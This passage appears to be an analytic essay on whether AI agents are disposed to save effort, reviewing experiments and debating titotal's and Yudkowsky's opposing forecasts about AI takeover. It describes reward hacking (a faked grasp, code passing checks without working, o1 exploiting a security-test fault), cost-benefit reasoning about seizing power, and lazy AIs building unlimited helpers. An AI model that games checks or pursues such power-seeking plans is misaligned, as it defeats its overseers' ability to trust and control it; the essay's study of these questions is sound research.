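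A language model can do more computation on a question by writing more tokens before it answers, although Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no effort to adjust because the architecture fixes the computation for each question. Their experiment also left little room for improvement on four of its eight tasks, where the models' average score was already at least 90% without any mention of money. The researchers had also set models with adjustable reasoning to a high level and capped each response at 2,048 tokens.

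Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models more open-ended work: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to infer how it ranked the outcomes. These rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote for a competition in which a win would supposedly fund an outcome it ranked either high or low.

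A panel of AI judges compared the results without seeing which outcome had been promised. Work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of non-tied comparisons, about what chance would give. The models' preferences were consistent, but offering them what they preferred did not improve their work.

Telling the models to try harder improved their writing. Work written with an appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons against work written without one, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, winning 61.2% of comparisons. The appeal made essays about 17 words longer and reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But in separate ratings, the essays also had deeper arguments and the reports had more concrete recommendations. The models had therefore not been doing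 their best by default, contrary to what Belotti and colleagues concluded.

Nahum and colleagues found that rewards affected which task a model chose more than how well it did the task. Promising models $1,000 made them much more likely to choose a task, but did not reliably improve their work. Telling a model that the task was meaningless or that trying was futile did reduce its effort, the quality of its work and the length of its answers. But a model given the futility message was also told there was no point in trying hard, so it may simply have been following an instruction.

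These results complicate a common test for laziness, raising the reward to see whether the agent does more. Promised money is not part of the reward the model was trained to pursue, and nobody pays the model afterwards, so a model that ignores the offer may still tend to save effort. A researcher could test this better by changing the actual reward in training, or by training the agent in an environment where points count and then telling it how many points a task is worth.

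### Whether one disposition explains the results

A general tendency to save effort would explain why agents close cases early and choose fewer temperature conversions. But agents also often think at length about easy problems, keep trying a broken search tool and change working code, which is the opposite of what such a tendency would produce.

In a further experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues gave the same two models 150 bug reports with an incomplete or incorrect fix already in the code, so the agent did need to make a change. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 77.3% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70.7%. When given only the bug report as the instruction, both models edited the code more often when the bug was completely fixed than when work remained. The incomplete fixes came from a weaker model's failures, so these cases may have been harder than average. But a fixed penalty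 on effort would not make an agent do more when there is less to do. The models seem to have trouble recognising whether a fix is complete.

The fourth instruction in the table, a single sentence, made both models edit less, whether or not the code needed changes. It reduced unnecessary edits to correct code, but raised the share of incomplete fixes that the models left alone to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini and 81.3% for Claude.

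A narrower version of the idea, in which agents avoid planning and checking but use tokens and actions freely, fits only some of the agents. It fits those that could not find a route through the health-care cases and those that edited code without first reproducing the bug, but not the reasoning models that kept checking answers they already had, or the search agents, which had already judged the results useless. One could give each kind of effort a separate weight and let it vary from task to task, but the theory would then predict very little.

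The evidence better fits different causes for different behaviours than a single cause for all of them. Agents sometimes lack the skill to plan, training rewards habits such as retrying or making a change, and the wording of a request affects how much they do. Experiments strongly support the effect of wording, but the role of training in unnecessary edits is still mostly a hypothesis.

The preference for shorter tedious tasks remains the best candidate for a real aversion to some kinds of work. It could matter in practice if an agent has thousands of records to check and some freedom to decide how many to do. The aversion would not extend to all work, and the same agent might write twice as many crossword clues as it needed to.

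## Predictions about AI risk drawn from what training favours

Some writers use what training finds or favours to predict how hard a much more capable AI would try, and they reach opposite conclusions. In an October 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that advanced AI may be too lazy to conquer the world. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that laziness would not last in an extremely capable AI.

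### A forecast of lazy AI

titotal is responding to Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who argue that an AI trained to maximise reward would learn to deceive people when it could get away with it. titotal largely agrees, but points out that people mostly lie for petty reasons, such as pretending to be ill to get a day off work. AI might similarly become deceitful, sycophantic and lazy, where laziness means cutting corners and scoring well through low-effort cheats. titotal uses these words only for what an AI does, and presents the forecast as plausible rather than proven.

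The argument has five steps:

1. Training tries out many behaviours and reinforces those that score well. It finds cheats first. The simulated claw learned to fake a grasp because faking is "less complicated and therefore easier to find".
2. These cheats take little effort.
3. Developers also select models that use few resources, because computing is expensive.
4. AI will therefore tend to be lazy, and systems that spend resources on grand plans will lose out to systems that don't.
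5. Conquering the world would take an enormous effort, so a lazy AI is unlikely to try.

The first step applies the learning-order claim to cheats. The second combines two kinds of difficulty. titotal writes that stacking a brick is harder than flipping it, both in the time it takes and in the thought needed to work it out. The time goes into carrying out the solution and the thought into finding it. The corridor robot shows that a solution can be easy to find but slow to carry out.

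titotal then moves from what is easy for training to find to what the agent is disposed to do, asking why the claw wouldn't just hover in front of the ball if its bosses let it get away with that. This describes an agent that knows two ways to win approval and picks the less demanding one. But a few lines later, titotal gives a technical description in which training found the fake grasp before the real one. If the claw had never found a real grasp, it could not have chosen the fake one for being easier.

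By the fifth step, the AI is comparing plans it has never carried out and rejecting one because of the work involved. This requires the AI's penalty on effort, λ, to be above zero in situations unlike training, and finding an easy cheat first during training is no reason to expect that. Yoshua Bengio's example of made-up research results, as quoted by Nolan, relies on a similar unsupported inference, since the model cheats if it "deems it easier and more efficient".

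titotal also has a reason to doubt AI conquest that doesn't depend on laziness, which is that the attempt would probably fail. Suppose an AI can get 100 units of whatever it values by cooperating, or 1,000 by seizing power, and gets nothing if it tries and fails. With a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth 50 on average, so even an AI indifferent to effort should cooperate. With a 20% chance, it is worth 200, and the AI would need some other reason to hold back. This protection therefore weakens as the AI becomes more capable.

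### The mouse and the stopwatch

titotal illustrates the forecast with a researcher who wants to train mice to solve mazes. The researcher can't see into the maze and only times how long the cheese takes to disappear. The walls have weak spots that a mouse can squeeze through. An honest mouse takes the long route, while a cheating mouse goes through a wall and reaches the cheese in seconds. The researcher keeps the faster mice, so eventually only cheats remain. If the researcher blocks one gap, the mice find another.

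This result depends on the researcher timing the mice. Suppose the long route takes 60 seconds and the gap takes 5. Even if the gaps were so well hidden that most mice learned the long route first, the researcher would still keep any mouse that found one. If the researcher recorded only whether the mouse ate the cheese, both routes would score the same, and the mice's choice could depend on which route was easier to learn. They might then settle on the long route, as the corridor robot did.

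The maze therefore rewards one kind of economy, saving time. It doesn't even favour mice that dislike exertion, since a mouse, like the delivery robot, can save time by sprinting.

### Cost and imitation

The maze does fit titotal's argument about developers' costs. If two models seem equally good at programming, but one costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to respond, a company will probably drop the expensive one. That choice selects directly for low effort, regardless of how easily each model learned its methods.

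When the two models are equally good, the company selects an economical model. But if it can't tell good work from work that only looks good, it may select a lazy one. Suppose a careful model is right 95% of the time and a hasty one 85%, but the company's tests give both a score of 90%. The company then picks the hasty model because it costs less. titotal cites a 2025 test by METR in which an AI agent's code passed the automatic checks on 38% of programming tasks, but none of it was ready to use without further human work. This shows that tests can miss faults, although it doesn't show that the agent was saving effort.

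Training that favours using less computation also does not necessarily produce an AI with modest aims. A model that uses few tokens per task could still try to acquire money or computers if this helped it reach a goal. titotal argues that an AI planning how to be the best Go player in ten thousand years would lose to one that concentrated on the current game. But this argument is an example of what Carlsmith called the "contributors to reward" frame, in which the winner uses its computation for something more useful and does not necessarily use less of it.

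titotal's other argument is that language models learn to imitate people, and slacking at work is far more common among people than trying to rule the world. This doesn't depend on ease of learning either, and it could explain the preference for shorter tedious tasks that Wang and colleagues measured. But people have reasons to slack that a model may lack. They get tired, and as titotal notes, most of the profit from an employee's extra work goes to shareholders. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted by Willison (2026), sees the opposite fault in language models: "Work costs nothing to an LLM", so they pile up code that a lazy programmer would have kept simple.

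The rarity of would-be conquerors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that nobody has credibly offered easygoing people the chance to take over the world, so we can't infer much from the fact that they haven't done it.

### A forecast of relentless AI

Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the companion's pages on laziness make many of the same points as the essay. According to these pages, developers could train a model to behave like a lazy person and say it doesn't want to work too hard, or even, at great expense, penalise it for doing more than a task required. But *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that this would be only "a surface patch", which would not survive as the AI became able to cure cancer or modify itself.

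The page's main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is "a simpler and more stable deep structure" for planning than pushing only a little. A robustly lazy planner would also have to avoid building anything that pushed harder or trying too hard to push by exactly the right amount. The page describes the greater simplicity of pushing as a recurring lesson of all the research on the problem, but cites no study.

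Yudkowsky gives two arguments for it. The first uses Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn although it has no feelings about winning. A version that gave up a pawn or two when it was certain to win anyway would need something extra. The second concerns utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. Yudkowsky argues that a function covering everything the agent knows about is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort.

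These arguments show that a limit can lengthen the description of an agent, but not that gradient descent has trouble learning the limit. In the grokking experiments, networks learned a long list of separate answers before they learned a short rule for addition. Stockfish's search procedure is also poor evidence of what gradient descent would find, because engineers wrote it.

Not every kind of limit makes a planner more complicated. One planner might examine all its plans and choose the best, while another examines them one at a time and takes the first with at least a 95% chance of success. The second needs a threshold but doesn't need to remember the best plan so far, so neither is clearly simpler. The claim that limits add complexity is more convincing for the robust laziness the companion describes, because rules against powerful helpers or successors would add more complexity than a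 threshold does.

Another of the companion's pages, *The Road to Wanting*, uses a thermostat as one of the simplest mechanisms that behaves a little as if it wants something. The thermostat heats a house below 70°F, cools it above 74°F, and does nothing in between. It doesn't plan, so the example can't refute a claim about planners, but it does show that a simple mechanism can steer towards a target and stop when it gets there. It can fail to stop, though, if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, because it then runs the heater indefinitely.

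The simplicity premise could be tested directly by training the same network to plan with and without a limit, then measuring how long each behaviour took to learn and which survived further training on harder tasks. Without such evidence, a confident forecast of relentless AI has much the same weakness as titotal's, because both extrapolate from a general idea about what training favours to an agent's behaviour in situations that training never covered.

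### Training on hard problems

Several of the companion's other points don't depend on the simplicity premise. The most general is that nobody knows how to give an AI any goal or disposition robustly enough for it to carry over to superintelligence. If so, developers can't rely on laziness as a safeguard. But this leaves it uncertain what the AI would be like, and doesn't by itself make a relentless AI more likely.

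*Can we just make it lazy?*, the companion's shorter page on the subject, adds that users don't want AI to be lazy about their requests, so lazy AI would be less profitable. titotal also argues from profit, but predicts that AI will be lazy. Both can be partly right, because profit depends on revenue as well as cost. Suppose an agent can spend $10 on computing to do a job worth $50, or $100 to do one worth $1,000. The smaller job earns $40 and the larger one $900, so the company wants an agent that will take on the larger job. It would prefer an agent that could do that job with $60 of computing. Competition therefore favours agents that waste little computing but keep working when the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost.

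Yudkowsky also describes how training could produce persistence. OpenAI rewarded its 2024 model o1 for reasoning that reached correct answers to difficult questions, and the model learned to notice errors, backtrack and try other approaches. It later worked around a fault in a security test instead of giving up. On this account, training on increasingly hard problems teaches a model to try harder because trying harder earns reward, whether or not that is simpler. The overthinking that Wu and colleagues observed fits this explanation, but the agents that closed health-care cases early show that training doesn't produce persistence everywhere.

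*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes the related claim that being good at long projects is more or less the same thing as behaving as if one wants things. One objection is that a system could be good at identifying which action would produce the most of something without pursuing that thing. If asked about a different goal, it might simply answer the new question. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of the book, finds that the two sides have different intuitions about which tasks require dangerous AI, and that neither can do much better than exchange comparisons.

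### Harder-working helpers

The companion's best-known argument is that a very lazy person might create a tireless servant to do all their work. A lazy AI could likewise build a diligent one. Stuart Armstrong made a version of this argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches some level, while a maximiser always seeks more. If U is the utility and E means the expected value, then

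E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Turning itself into a maximiser may therefore be an easy way for the satisficer to reach its target.

A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She enters a game that gives her 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. If she is still a satisficer when she wins, she will accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

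Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. It may be indifferent between a modest plan and a dangerous one, and the definition doesn't determine which it will choose. Armstrong accepted that Sally could have avoided the problem by committing to a complete strategy in advance, but she would then be acting like a maximiser.

Whether an agent that dislikes effort does a job itself or builds a helper to do it can depend on whether it counts the helper's effort. Suppose the job is worth 10, the effort penalty λ is 0.01 per unit, and the agent needs 500 units to do the job or 50 to build a helper, which then needs 500. If the agent counts only its own effort, doing the job leaves a net value of 5 and building the helper leaves 9.5, so it builds the helper. If it also counts the helper's effort, delegating leaves only 4.5, so it does the job itself.

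Even if a lazy AI doesn't count its helper's work as its own effort, a modest helper may take as little effort to build as a relentless one. Ordinary laziness gives an AI no reason to avoid creating something dangerous, which is a serious weakness in laziness as a safeguard. But this doesn't show that a lazy AI would usually create such a thing.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI might also stop because it has everything it wants. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* answers that this is unlikely, because one insatiable preference is enough to make the whole set insatiable. A simple formula shows why. Let

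U = min(x, 10) + 0.001y

where x and y are amounts of two things the AI wants. Beyond 10, more x is worth nothing, but more y always adds a little. An AI indifferent to effort would keep collecting y for as long as it could.

A penalty on effort changes this. If each unit of y takes one unit of effort and λ is 0.01, the penalty for collecting a unit is ten times its value, so the AI stops. But if the AI becomes capable enough to collect a unit with 0.05 units of effort, the penalty falls to 0.0005, half the unit's value, and the AI should start again. The companion includes a similar point about people, who can get more done with the same effort as they become smarter and richer. An AI could therefore be lazy and still become more ambitious as it became more capable.

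Some writers see a use for preferences that are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but whose desire for high scores makes its work sloppy. Giving it the high scores might let it concentrate on helping. This could work even if the AI also had insatiable preferences, provided those were its preferences for helping.

In small experiments, however, capping a reward has not reliably produced agents that finish their work and then stop. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that could earn only a limited total reward for relieving simulated needs. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it would have earned more reward. A modest penalty for resetting the reward signal got them to do the task again. The experiment doesn't show that the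 agents left the task unsolved to avoid effort.

### How much the order of learning should change a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a future agent will be lazy, then finds out that its network learned easy features first. How much should they change their estimate?

The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the agent is lazy divided by its probability if the agent isn't. Bayes' rule says that

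new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If lazy and diligent networks both learn easy features first 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio for that observation is 1, so the estimate stays at 30%.

Ease of learning and effort-saving behaviour may be weakly connected. For example, small agents that explore at random are more likely to find short solutions first. If 96% of lazy agents and 80% of diligent ones learned easy features first, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise the odds to about 0.51 and the probability to 34%. The connection could also run the other way, as in Graves's experiment, where networks that learned faster ran for longer. A ratio of 1/1.2 would lower the estimate to 26%.

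Collecting more examples of networks that learn easy features first doesn't help much, because they mostly reflect the same fact about how gradient descent works. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and raise the estimate to 73%, but these observations are not independent. Once we expect almost any network to learn in this order, seeing it again gives us almost no evidence about whether a particular agent is lazy.

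Evidence that gradient descent favours simple features would support the forecast of relentless AI only if relentless agents were more likely than easygoing ones to come from networks that favoured simple features as they learned.

An experimenter would learn much more by running the test that varies effort in a situation unlike training. Suppose that when the higher-reward option takes more effort, 80% of lazy agents switch to an easier option with a slightly lower reward, but only 5% of other agents do. The table compares this test with the order of learning, using invented probabilities and the same 30% starting estimate.

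| Observation | Probability if lazy | Probability if not lazy | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns easy features first, no connection with laziness | 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| Learns easy features first, weak connection | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Gives up a little reward to avoid extra effort | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% |
| Keeps the better-paid option despite extra effort | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 8% |

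Watching what agents do without a task is also a more direct test of their dispositions than the order of learning. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 such runs, in which no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is slightly reassuring, but an agent with nothing to do has little use for extra capabilities, whether it is lazy or not. The sample is also small. If agents asked for more capabilities in 15% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no requests in 18 runs.

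To inform forecasts about AI risk, the experimenter should also let the agent delegate. A sandboxed agent could choose between doing a long job itself, using a limited helper, and starting a more powerful helper with unlimited resources. If the agent avoided the work but regularly started the unlimited helper, it would show the kind of laziness described as a risk in the companion.
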